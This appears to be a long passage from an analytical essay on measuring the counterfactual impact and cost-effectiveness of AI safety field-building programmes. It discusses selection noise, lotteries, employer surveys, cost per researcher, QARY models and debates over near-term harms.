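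Noisy scores are mostly an advantage when comparing applicants near the threshold. One senior researcher revisited early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers and rated each person again. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had first been rated "below average". If ratings are that unreliable, a half-point difference between two applicants is very weak evidence of which is better, so comparing them is fair.

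Noise causes problems when researchers combine scores from different panels. A reader who had managed technical hiring described a recruitment round that failed because interviewers had different ideas of a strong candidate, and this disagreement wasn't visible in the final score. Similarly, one mentor may give a 7 to an applicant whom another would give a 5. It helps to measure how far each applicant's score is from their own panel's threshold. Where two people scored the same application, researchers can also check how closely they agreed.

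The person with ML4Good experience objected, more seriously, that ML4Good runs its bootcamps mainly for the best three participants, whose later work may outweigh that of the other 12 combined. A threshold study never compares those three with anyone. The auditor answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so the programme may make more difference to people near the threshold.

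A programme could have a large effect on applicants near its admission threshold and a small effect on the participants who would contribute most. Suppose that three people in a cohort of 15 would each do 20 times as much good in the field as any of the others. If the programme raises everyone's chance of entering the field by 15 percentage points, these three account for 83% of its benefit. If they were nearly certain to enter anyway, and the programme raises their chance by only 2 points while still raising the others' by 15, they account for 40%. A study comparing applicants just above and just below the threshold would report 15 points in either case if these three were well above it. Such a study can help a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the programme should exist.

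### Lotteries

A lottery could measure the effect on strong applicants too. If a programme chose at random among all the people it wanted to admit, the winners and losers would be alike on average in every respect, including determination and talent. A lottery could also use the smaller sample that a simple comparison needs. One reader of the audit, who works in global health, proposed running a single MATS round this way.

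MATS objected that it cannot force its unpaid mentors to accept fellows they did not choose, and that good mentors seem much rarer than good fellows. If a lottery gave a leading researcher a weaker fellow, it would waste scarce mentoring time, and the researcher might not mentor again. This is a strong argument against a lottery among all qualified applicants.

The argument is weaker against a lottery among candidates whom a mentor considers equal. A mentor with one place left could name two people and choose between them at random, and would never have to supervise someone they didn't want. If each of the 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waiting list had been in such a pair, the round would have produced 63 winners and 63 losers. Three such rounds would produce 189 of each, just above the 170 required. Mentors will often have a clear preference, so it would take more rounds or more programmes.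 This version would also leave out the very best applicants, because mentors would admit them without a lottery.

Near-miss applicants already lose places for reasons close to chance, and a programme that announces the lottery in advance is at least honest about the role of chance. Losing this way may still seem unfair, especially to somebody whose career could depend on the fellowship. One reader suggested giving the losers a certificate confirming that they had qualified. The certificate might soften the discouragement Bol and colleagues found, and employers could take it into account. It would also make the losers more employable than ordinary rejected applicants, which would slightly reduce the measured effect.

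Randomly assigning applicants to one of two programmes would leave fewer people without a place than randomly assigning them to a programme or to none. Such a trial would show which programme works better, but not whether either is better than no programme.

### The argument from urgency

MATS objected more broadly that the field has only a few years before AI reaches human level, so every cohort matters. The programme's most important results, such as new organisations, usually take 6 to 18 months to appear after a fellowship. A trial begun in 2027 might produce findings in 2029, too late to act on them. MATS asked instead for quicker methods, such as having experts assess fellows' research at the end of the programme. Those assessments could help MATS choose better fellows, but they would not show who would have entered the field without it.

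The auditor replied that urgency was a reason to choose a retrospective study. By December 2026, at least 18 months had passed since every admission decision made before June 2025. Researchers could study those applicants now without rejecting anyone new, assigning mentors fellows they did not want, or delaying a cohort. A study of MATS would have to use individual mentors' rankings, because MATS did not review applications centrally until summer 2026.

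In a retrospective study, a programme that already holds the data could try several definitions of success, keep the most flattering one, and publish nothing if they all looked bad. A trial largely avoids this problem. One remedy is to publish the definitions and the planned analysis, with a date, before anyone links scores to careers. The people who look up careers should also not know who attended. That is hard when a LinkedIn profile mentions the fellowship, but an assistant could first copy each person's current job into a separate file.

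Programmes also need a lawful basis for using the data, because applicants supplied their details to apply for a place, not to take part in a study of their careers. The auditor recommended either asking past applicants for new consent or documenting why the programme has a legitimate interest in the research. The auditor also recommended replacing names with codes and reporting nothing about individuals. Asking for consent biases the sample if rejected applicants are less likely to agree. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would avoid most of this difficulty, provided that refusing does not affect selection.

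Supervising a fellow takes hours that a mentor could spend on something else, and some MATS alumni thought the programme had harmed their prospects. These are reasons to doubt another reader's view that measurement is a waste because the programmes obviously work and harm nobody. The better version of the urgency argument is that a study should be cheap and able to change a decision. A retrospective comparison of near-miss applicants could meet both conditions, since funders will make many of their largest grants after its results are available.

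### Asking the employer

Even a perfect lottery for places would not show whether fellows took jobs that other candidates would have done equally well. Participants in the French job-search trial probably took such jobs.

The auditor suggested asking each hiring manager, at the time of the hire, who the other finalists were and what the manager would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. At that point the manager still has the interview scores and remembers the other finalists. A year later, a manager who is happy with the new colleague may have forgotten how close the decision was.

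Suppose employers answer this for 40 alumni of one fellowship. In 22 cases they would have hired an equally good finalist, in 10 they would have hired someone who would do 80% as much, and in 8 they would have left the post empty. The 40 hires then added

8 + (10 × 0.2) = 10 workers

or a quarter of a worker each. If a threshold study finds that 60% of fellows are in safety jobs and that 45% would have been anyway, the fellowship deserves credit for a quarter of its placements. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 of a worker per placement, less than a third of the 0.2 assumed for Nadia. The multiplication assumes that alumni who owe their careers to the fellowship are as hard to replace as the rest. They may be easier to replace, since the strongest alumni were probably the most likely to enter the field anyway.

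Two further questions would improve the survey. The first is whether the job existed before the organisation met the fellow, since some organisations create a post for somebody they want to hire. If it did not, the fellow displaced no other finalist, though the organisation might have spent the money on something else. The second is how much the manager thinks it would have cost to find the same person without the fellowship. These estimates would put a value on the screening that fellowships do for employers, which counts of new entrants do not measure.

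Employers' answers will not be fully reliable, because people like to think they chose well and may exaggerate the gap between the person they hired and the runner-up. Interview scores recorded before the decision offer a partial check. Researchers could follow the runners-up, with their consent, to find out whether they took other safety jobs or left the field. If an employer says it had three equally good finalists but vacancy records show that it took six months to fill the next similar post, its answer was probably too optimistic.

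## What each outcome costs and how funders decide

A funder who has estimated how many people a programme added to the field can calculate the cost per person. The result depends heavily on which outcome the funder divides the cost by. A hypothetical fellowship spends $1 million on 40 fellows. Eighteen months later, 24 of them (60%) have safety jobs, but 18 (45%) would have had such jobs anyway. If employers could have filled the remaining six fellows' posts with people three-quarters as good, the field gained the equivalent of 1.5 workers.

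| What the funder counts | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | $25,000 |
| Placements | 24 | $42,000 |
| People who would not otherwise have entered the field | 6 | $167,000 |
| Additional workers, after allowing for replacement | 1.5 | $667,000 |

A programme that reports $42,000 and a critic who reports $667,000 could agree on all the facts. The $667,000 figure leaves out any safety work that the runners-up do elsewhere, and none of the four figures includes the time a programme saves.

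BlueDot's 2022 alignment course is a real example of the cost rising in this way. It cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. That is £1,220 for each of the 123 who were working on AI safety two years later, or £1,430 each after leaving out the 18 who already did such work. It is £7,500 for each of the 20 who BlueDot thought would not otherwise have entered the field. Those 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied in January 2022, but ChatGPT came out that November, and some might have become interested without the course. If half would have, the cost doubles to £15,000 each, which is still low.

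### Full costs

A programme's full cost includes staff pay and overheads as well as direct spending on participants. A typical ML4Good bootcamp, for example, chooses about 20 people from 130 to 150 applicants and costs about €30,000, or €1,500 a participant. Most of that pays for staff, so leaving out their salaries would make the bootcamp look several times cheaper than it is.

The full cost per outcome in ML4Good's 2026 assessment can depend heavily on assumptions about alumni who did not answer its survey. Suppose a €30,000 bootcamp has 20 alumni, ten of them reply, and four of those ten work in AI safety. Counting only those four gives a cost of €7,500 each. If the other ten did equally well, there are eight successes at €3,750 each, and if they did half as well, there are six at €5,000. Without a comparison group, none of these figures measures the cost of adding someone to the field.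 The cost also depends on which participants the bootcamp is meant for. If its value comes mainly from the best three, as one person who has selected participants believes, it costs €10,000 for each of them.

Even a full budget omits the time of unpaid mentors. If 20 mentors each spend five hours a week on a 12-week fellowship, they give up 1,200 hours in total, more than half a year of a senior researcher's work. The field loses whatever research they would have done in that time.

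### The assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts people in small teams to work on a research project, has the best-documented cost per new researcher. Its organisers commissioned the estimate from Arb Research, whose two directors had attended the camp. Sam Holton led the work and investigated independently, though the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. One of the directors, Gavin Leech, was also among the few survey respondents who said the camp had been pivotal to their career.

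Holton looked for a change in what participants published. Of the 101 people who attended three online camps, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting their camp project. Holton removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of attendees) who had plausibly changed direction. This count may miss experienced machine-learning researchers who moved into safety because of the camp, and it may include people who published one paper but did not go on to a career in the field.

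The survey gave a very different range. Four of the 24 people who replied (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The survey covered 249 people, so the share falls to 1.6% if none of those who didn't reply would have said the same. Arb Research settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. Sampling error alone in a count of eight out of 101 would justify a range about that wide. Some people's careers may also have been misjudged, so 70% is too confident.

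A camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, depending on how well funded it is. The estimates follow from these figures:

| | Camp costs $60,000 | Camp costs $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% become researchers because of it | $6,000 each | $30,000 each |
| 5% do | $12,000 each | $60,000 each |
| 1.6% do | $37,500 each | $187,500 each |

Arb Research estimates a main range of $12,000 to $30,000, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. The bottom row is based on the survey's most pessimistic result, which Arb did not convert into a cost. All these estimates may be too low because the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety.

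The estimate counts only the camp's own spending. One reader of the assessment left a job, spent four months on a camp project while taking an introductory course, then attended two MATS programmes and lived on research grants for a year. If the camp, the course and MATS each reported their own cost for producing this researcher, each figure would be too low because it would omit what the others spent.

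Holton compared the camp with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people to retrain, which averaged $53,000 a year. The camp looked cheaper even if every such grant had produced a new researcher. A comparison with MATS is less straightforward. One of the camp's organisers put its cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS cost about $50,000. At that price, MATS could not produce a new researcher for $30,000 even if every fellow became a researcher because of it. MATS could well cost more now, since the stipend and computing allowance alone can reach $67,200 for a technical fellow in the winter 2027 round.

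Cost per new researcher is also a poor measure for MATS, whose main aim is speed. MATS pointed out that many of the applicants it rejects are already proficient researchers or engineers. A year of work from such a person may be worth several from a beginner, but a simple count of new researchers gives both the same weight.

### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, tried to solve this problem in 2023. It built models that measured programmes in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs, and published one set of results in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. One QARY is 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of AI systems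 to withstand inputs designed to fool them. The models scale other work up or down relative to this standard.

For each participant, the model calculates

*Q* = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

The terms are:

- *s*, the value of the person's role compared with a research scientist's
- *a*, the person's research ability
- *h*, the share of a full working year spent on research
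- *r*, the relevance of the topic
- *p*, productivity compared with the person's own peak
- *d*, a discount for research done later
- *k*, the probability that the person is still working in AI

The integral adds these up over 60 years. The benefit of a programme is the difference it makes to *Q*, summed over its participants, and its cost-effectiveness is

(QARYs with the programme − QARYs without it) / cost in millions of dollars

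In a simple example from the model's developers, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work from year 2 to year 60, on adversarial robustness if they had attended the programme and on something irrelevant to safety if they had not. Before the model's other adjustments, each undergraduate adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs. The ten together add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

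The actual programmes varied widely. The Atlas Fellowship gave high-school students scholarships and a ten-day course on reasoning that included some AI safety. MLSS was a summer course for undergraduates that the Center had already replaced. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, researchers competed for prizes by working on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. The Center also modelled a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, and compared all of these with paying someone to study trojans.

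| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
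| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Taken literally, the table implies that a $5,200 party did more good than the whole $9 million fellowship. At about $15 a head, the party would have had roughly 350 guests, each accounting for about 0.4 QARYs, or five months of ordinary robustness research. This result depends on the model's assumption that many guests, some of them professors, moved a tiny part of their future work to more relevant topics. The assumption may be right, but no follow-up survey could detect such a small change, and the estimate would be close to zero if the guests' work had not changed.

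Even if the averages in the table are right, they don't show how much a programme would achieve with more money. The Center also modelled a version of the workshop with $75,000 less for awards. That version cost $35,000 and added 250 QARYs, or about 7,000 per $1 million. The extra $75,000 added only 110 more, or about 1,500 per $1 million. A funder considering a larger grant should compare that lower rate with what its other options would achieve.

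### The assumptions behind the results

The weight for relevance has the largest effect on the estimates. The Center gave trojans research 10 times the weight of adversarial robustness, and some other topics 100 times. When it modelled a prize like the Trojan Detection Challenge on a topic with a weight of 100, the estimate rose from 390 to 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, though that prize also cost $15,000 less. The developers accept that reasonable people could disagree about relevance enough to change a result a thousandfold.

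The discount reduces the totals nearly as much. The model treats research done next year as worth 20% less than research done today, partly because early work can shape a small field. A third-year undergraduate might finish a doctorate in eight years, and at this rate six years of research done then would equal one year now. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, because better models would be available to study, one year now would equal less than three months then. Together with the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI, the discount cuts the estimate for undergraduate stipends from 18,000 to 340 QARYs per $1 million and the estimate for Atlas from 340 to 4.7. The discount affects the ranking of the student programmes much less, since most of their participants would start research at similar times.

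The weights for different roles would also mislead a funder today. A professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a research scientist. Nadia, a software engineer who now builds evaluations, might count as a tenth of a scientist, and the operations manager whose arrival made her job possible would not be counted. The Center acknowledged that QARYs exclude everyone who does not produce research, including politicians and lobbyists.

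The Center based its inputs on surveys of practitioners and its staff's judgement, and said that most were first guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The key organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss its figures, so the Center chose optimistic ones where it was very unsure.

Readers had trouble tracing some of the numbers. In the comparison with direct funding, the model assumes the scientist has ten times average ability and trojans research has ten times the standard relevance. One year of the scientist's work is then worth 100 QARYs, or 84 after small adjustments. A reader who checked the code found every ability parameter set to 1, and also got an average ability of 1 for all the models. The published 84 requires the tenfold figure, so the developers probably entered it somewhere else. If the scientist had average ability, they would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million instead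 of 170, and every programme in the table except Atlas would beat direct funding. Assuming ten times average ability for the paid scientist but roughly average ability for the students favours direct funding, unless a funder can reliably pick such people.

Another reader asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's own views, and whether it had changed its programmes because of the results. Nobody answered in the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*. When the Center published the models, it said they were already helping it evaluate programmes, but there is little public evidence that other funders adopted the QARY. Its clearest later use was in a discussion of AI Safety Camp.

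### Reworking one estimate

In that discussion, Holton tried to convert the camp's results into QARYs. At $30,000 each, $1 million produces about 33 new researchers. If each contributes ten years of research, and each year counts as one QARY, the total is

($1,000,000 / $30,000) × 10 ≈ 333 QARYs

Another reader objected that this was far too high under the Center's own assumptions. At a 20% annual discount rate, even an endless career is worth only five present-day years, and many of the camp's alumni had become engineers, who count a tenth as much as scientists in the model. Holton recalculated with 4.5 discounted years and counted only half of the alumni as scientists, which gave 75. A three-year delay before alumni started work would roughly halve that figure.

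Shorter timelines reduce the estimate more directly. If human research will matter for only three more years, as some forecasts of AI automation imply, and all the recruits start at once, $1 million buys 100 QARYs. Arb Research tried to count only people who would not otherwise have become researchers, but if half of those it counted would have entered the field anyway, the figure falls to 50 QARYs.

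Those figures cover the cost of recruiting people but not of employing them. Holton estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that it costs about $80,000 a year to support a safety researcher. Adding that salary to the recruitment cost changes the comparison:

| Assumption | QARYs per $1 million spent on recruitment | Recruitment cost per QARY | With an $80,000 salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years each | 333 | $3,000 | $83,000 |
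| Three years each | 100 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Three years each, half would have entered anyway | 50 | $20,000 | $100,000 |

The recruitment cost per QARY rises almost sevenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the total cost rises by only a fifth. A funder that will pay for both recruitment and salaries should therefore worry less about whether the camp costs $12,000 or $30,000 per researcher and more about whether the research is worth $80,000 a year. On the least favourable assumptions, adding a year of research through the camp costs $100,000, compared with $80,000 for paying someone already in the field who lacks a grant.

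A year of research from the camp costs a philanthropist much less, only $3,000 to $20,000, if a university, government or company pays the salaries. Arb Research made the same distinction and thought creating a researcher was slightly better than funding a typical project. If philanthropists pay the salaries, the new researcher's project competes with others for the same money. One reader pointed out that a strong new project displaces the weakest project that would otherwise have received a grant, rather than the next-best one, so the gain is the difference in value between the new project and that weakest one.

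### How a large funder uses such estimates

Coefficient Giving has kept its investigations of MATS private, but it has said more about how another of its teams judges career programmes. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) covers an open call for programmes that help people into high-impact work. Most of the grants had little to do with AI safety, since the call also covered animal welfare, climate and global health, where grants were concentrated most heavily.

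The call drew 474 applications, and the team awarded $13.1 million to 28 organisations. These included career-advice services and fellowships with links to effective altruism in six countries, including France, Sweden and Poland. The team judged these programmes by how many people each would move into high-impact work per dollar, and compared the result with the lowest return it would accept. If that minimum were one person per $50,000, the invented fellowship would pass if all its placements counted, at $42,000 each, but fail badly if only people who would not otherwise have entered the field counted, at $167,000 each.

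For about 85% of the money, the team's models produced an average estimate of roughly $5,500 in social benefit per dollar. If that held for all the grants, $13.1 million would produce benefits worth about $72 billion, which is very hard to believe. Coefficient Giving calls the estimates early and uncertain. Like the Center for AI Safety's models, they may be more useful for ranking similar grants than for judging how much good each one does.

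The team also acknowledged that it had forecast badly. It had put the chance of receiving more than 40 applications at 25% and had expected to award about $5 million. It had also expected the best proposals to resemble the career programmes it already knew, but many came from organisations outside effective altruism. Experienced grantmakers can evidently misjudge the size and makeup of a field they fund, which is a reason to let other people check their private estimates.

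Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* explains that, besides cost per career change, the careers team now gives weight to less direct benefits, such as influencing major funders, strengthening policy relationships and helping to start organisations that later raise large sums. A field-building programme could easily do more good in these ways than through its placements, as MATS may have done by bringing together the founders of Apollo Research. But these benefits are harder to predict or check, so including them makes it easier for grantmakers to justify grants they already favour.

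Applicants to the careers call monitored their results in very different ways, and Coefficient Giving is considering a project to set clearer standards and share them. A useful standard could be short, with each programme reporting its full cost, the number of people it admitted, how many held jobs of a stated kind 18 months later, and what share it assumes would have held them anyway, and why. Anyone could then calculate the first three rows of the invented fellowship's table for each programme. One grant from the careers call pays for a long-running fellowship for economists to measure its own long-term effects. AI safety funders could include money for this in their larger grants.

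### Whether funders should publish their assessments

Someone who had tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of AI safety grants for Manifund wanted Coefficient to publish its analyses of grants above $10 million. Coefficient's grantmakers presumably spend a lot of time on rough calculations for grants of that size, so publishing them would cost much less than commissioning new ones. Other donors could use the results, applicants could judge whether a fellowship was worth their time, and programmes could learn from those that did better. Readers could also find mistakes, as one may have done in the Center for AI Safety's ability parameters.

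Coefficient has reasons to keep parts of its assessments private. An assessment may contain blunt opinions about named staff, which a grantmaker would soften or leave out if everyone could read them. A programme that knew exactly how its funder scored it might also start admitting people who would get jobs quickly even without its help. Neither reason applies to the main inputs, such as the cost, the number of placements and the assumed share of participants who would have entered the field anyway, so Coefficient could publish those.

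The MATS staff member who doubted outside assessors' expertise pointed to a dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's ratings of the models' answers. Some people in the field think it has made AI safer, while others think it has mainly helped companies sell more powerful systems. An assessor who counted only papers and jobs could rate a programme highly for work that does harm.

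This is a good reason not to let such an assessor choose a relevance weight, which can change a QARY estimate a thousandfold. But an outside team could still publish the cost of each additional researcher, and each funder could then judge for itself whether the research is worth doing.

Programmes have little incentive to commission such work. The same staff member thought AI Safety Camp had paid for an assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that programmes with plenty of money had no strong reason to do the same. A large funder could give them one by requiring an outside assessment for its biggest grants. The staff member would fund an independent evaluator if that didn't create a conflict of interest, with MATS staff paying for assessments of MATS. Coefficient has a weaker version of this conflict, because a poor result for a programme it has backed for years would also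 count against its own judgement.

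## Whether the programmes neglect near-term harms, and how to measure it

The cost per additional researcher does not show which harms that researcher goes on to address. Critics object that AI safety programmes prepare people to prevent a future catastrophe but do too little about discrimination, fraud and unsafe advice from today's systems.

A programme can neglect near-term harms without setting back anyone who works on them. If a fellowship covers only catastrophic risk, and its donors and fellows would otherwise have had nothing to do with AI, work on discrimination carries on as before. Diversion is a more serious charge, because it means that near-term harms get less than they would have got without the programme. Critics claim that the programmes divert money, people or attention, and each claim depends on different facts:

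- **Money:** the donors would otherwise have paid for work on near-term harms, and nobody else made up the loss.
- **People:** participants would otherwise have worked on near-term harms, and their places went to weaker candidates or to nobody.
- **Attention:** voters, journalists and legislators who hear about catastrophe become less concerned about present harms, or have less time to deal with them.

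Diversion is also a loss only if the near-term work was worth more than the work that replaced it, so two people could agree on how much diversion a programme causes and still disagree about whether it is bad.

### The case against a field built around catastrophe

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community maintains its priorities. They looked at career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions, according to a summary from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Members then take their ideas into jobs at companies, universities and policy organisations. Nadia's career fits this account. Her introductory course taught a set of priorities, her mentor offered a project that matched them, and the job board listed employers who shared them. She never had to compare catastrophic risk with anything else.

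Medical schools also pass on their teachers' priorities, so this account does not show that the programmes' priorities are wrong. The process is more worrying when a few donors fund most of it, because one donor's mistake can spread through every stage of the pipeline.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a field restricted to preventing catastrophes is less effective at reducing harm. They would count any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They compare three research communities. The first ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but accepts only projects that use engineering methods. The third considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it ranks a project on biased hiring software at the bottom, however much good the project would do. They argue that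 this third community will miss some of the best projects and leave some of the most useful experts out of policy discussions.

They also argue that the two kinds of harm often have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained both. A narrow definition of AI safety can also turn into gatekeeping. Two teams might run much the same experiment on a current model, but only the team that adds an argument about future systems would count as doing AI safety.

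Part of this is simple logic, since choosing from all projects cannot give a worse result than choosing from some of them, provided the community can rank them correctly. That is hard, because someone has to compare a filter that blocks 10,000 abusive messages with a tiny reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, and may prefer whichever is easier to count. A community can also consider only catastrophe without leaving other harms unaddressed if other people are working on them, just as a heart charity can ignore cancer without hurting cancer patients.

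Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that a broader field would give catastrophic risk too little attention. They argue that work on catastrophic risk would still take priority wherever it prevented more harm than other work, but would no longer take priority automatically. They suspect that it does not prevent more harm, but they offer no estimate. Their practical advice does not depend on that suspicion. They want funders to consider research that does not mention catastrophe, and AI companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams. A fellowship could easily follow the first suggestion by inviting a few mentors who study near-term harms.

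### What safety researchers publish

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, provide the most detailed evidence for the critics. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years, eight mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

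| Share of papers that | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The definitions produce some of this contrast. Silva and Oduro classed research on social bias in language models as ethics unless it treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models, so few papers on racial bias would be among the 2,182. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the classification. One is how often safety papers mention race, but that still depends on which papers are classed as safety.

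The vocabulary researchers use and where they publish are better evidence. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences, which together published 2.5% of all the papers in the study. Silva and Oduro read only abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race in the body of a paper.

Several papers, published as ethics research, report that safety measures themselves harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These measures include hate-speech filters, methods for making models less toxic, and alignment training. An evaluator who tests a filter only for the abuse it lets through will miss that it also blocks ordinary speech in that dialect. The International Programme on AI Evaluation, which has a module on AI's effects on society, could teach evaluators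 to check for both errors.

The same study also found little research on catastrophe. Only 28 of the safety papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrusted models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Papers on interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training made up 72%. If so few papers are about catastrophe, it is hard to argue that they have displaced research on near-term harms.

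The 1.3% figure understates how much work was inspired by concern about catastrophe. Many people study interpretability because they hope to detect a dangerous model before it acts. Two other subjects in the study, supervising systems more capable than their supervisors and the theory of how artificial agents behave, are close to the usual worries about losing control of AI. Adding them brings the total to 178 papers, or 8.2%. The study also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the testing for dangerous capabilities appears.

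Even so, the figures support a different criticism. Most of these researchers study models rather than people, whichever harm they are concerned about, and 37% of the safety papers describe no harm at all. A fellowship that produces such papers may be neglecting both discrimination and catastrophe.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, seem to have found the opposite. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found many on practical problems in current systems. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can make a system misclassify what it sees. They conclude that AI safety has always been broader than existential risk, and that presenting it as narrower puts off researchers who would otherwise contribute.

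The two studies disagree mainly because they define safety differently. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words such as "safe", "robust" and "align" in papers about AI, which brings in ordinary reliability engineering. Silva and Oduro put most of that work in a separate category. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search also ended in November 2023 and excluded forum posts, which were the most common kind of publication by early MATS alumni. Their review is good evidence that many researchers make today's systems safer, but most of those researchers have probably had no contact with a field-building programme.

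### Where the money and people would otherwise have gone

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism who pay for programmes such as MATS and ARENA. It reports that Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. The programmes divert money from work on near-term harms only if these donors would otherwise fund that work. Coefficient organises this part of its giving around catastrophic risk, so it would be more likely to fund pandemic prevention instead than work on biased hiring software.

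The programmes do not seem to take much public research money either. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research, which is why so many organisations rely on philanthropists. The claim that the programmes displace work on near-term harms is more believable for government testing bodies and AI companies, whose staff test for several harms out of one budget. Silva and Oduro point out that most leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company that has promised to test for certain dangers will spend its testing budget on those first. People from field-building programmes helped spread this approach, but nobody has measured how much testing of near-term harms it replaced.

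Most participants were not heading for jobs in AI ethics. The median MATS scholar would probably have worked in AI anyway, and many other participants come from software engineering. As an invented example, suppose that 5 in every 100 fellows would otherwise have worked on near-term harms, and that employers could have replaced four of them with someone as good. Work on near-term harms would then lose one person per 100 fellows. A programme could replace these invented figures by asking applicants which other jobs and courses they are applying for.

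The diversion of senior people may be larger. Transformer cites two language researchers, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote in 2024 that demand for advisers from students and funders had drawn some academics in their field into mechanistic interpretability. Supervising these projects leaves them less time for other work, but whether this reduces research on near-term harms depends on what they studied before.

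The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from 80,000 Hours. In early 2025 it decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, because it considers this the most pressing problem. It then spent "somewhat less time" on other areas of its job board. It still lists jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but it relies more on outside evaluators to find them and may miss vacancies at newer organisations. Its advisers started approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, and its writers wrote new articles on AI-enabled seizures of power and catastrophic misuse.

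Staff time is limited, so spending more of it on one problem left less for others. But the areas 80,000 Hours names are not near-term harms from AI. The decision shows that a field-building organisation can divert effort from other good causes, but not whether work on algorithmic discrimination lost anything. The loss may also be small, since automation has cut the staff time each listing needs. 80,000 Hours could settle this by publishing its listings and clicks by problem area for the years before and after the change.

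### Public and political attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw attention away from immediate harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to a control group that read nothing or to groups that read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of one newspaper so that the groups would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

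Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing, this difference just missed the usual standard of significance (*P* = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, those who had read about catastrophe rated the impact 0.11 points higher (*P* = 0.45). That implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

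The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias. They are much weaker evidence about politics. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 8 out of 10, but a committee that spends its session on one bill has no time for another. The first two experiments also asked people to rank harms, which is closer to the choice a legislator faces, but the article's main results are ratings. A few headlines are also much less exposure than years of coverage. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes drew the suitably modest conclusion that talking about long-term dangers does not necessarily make people less alert to current ones.

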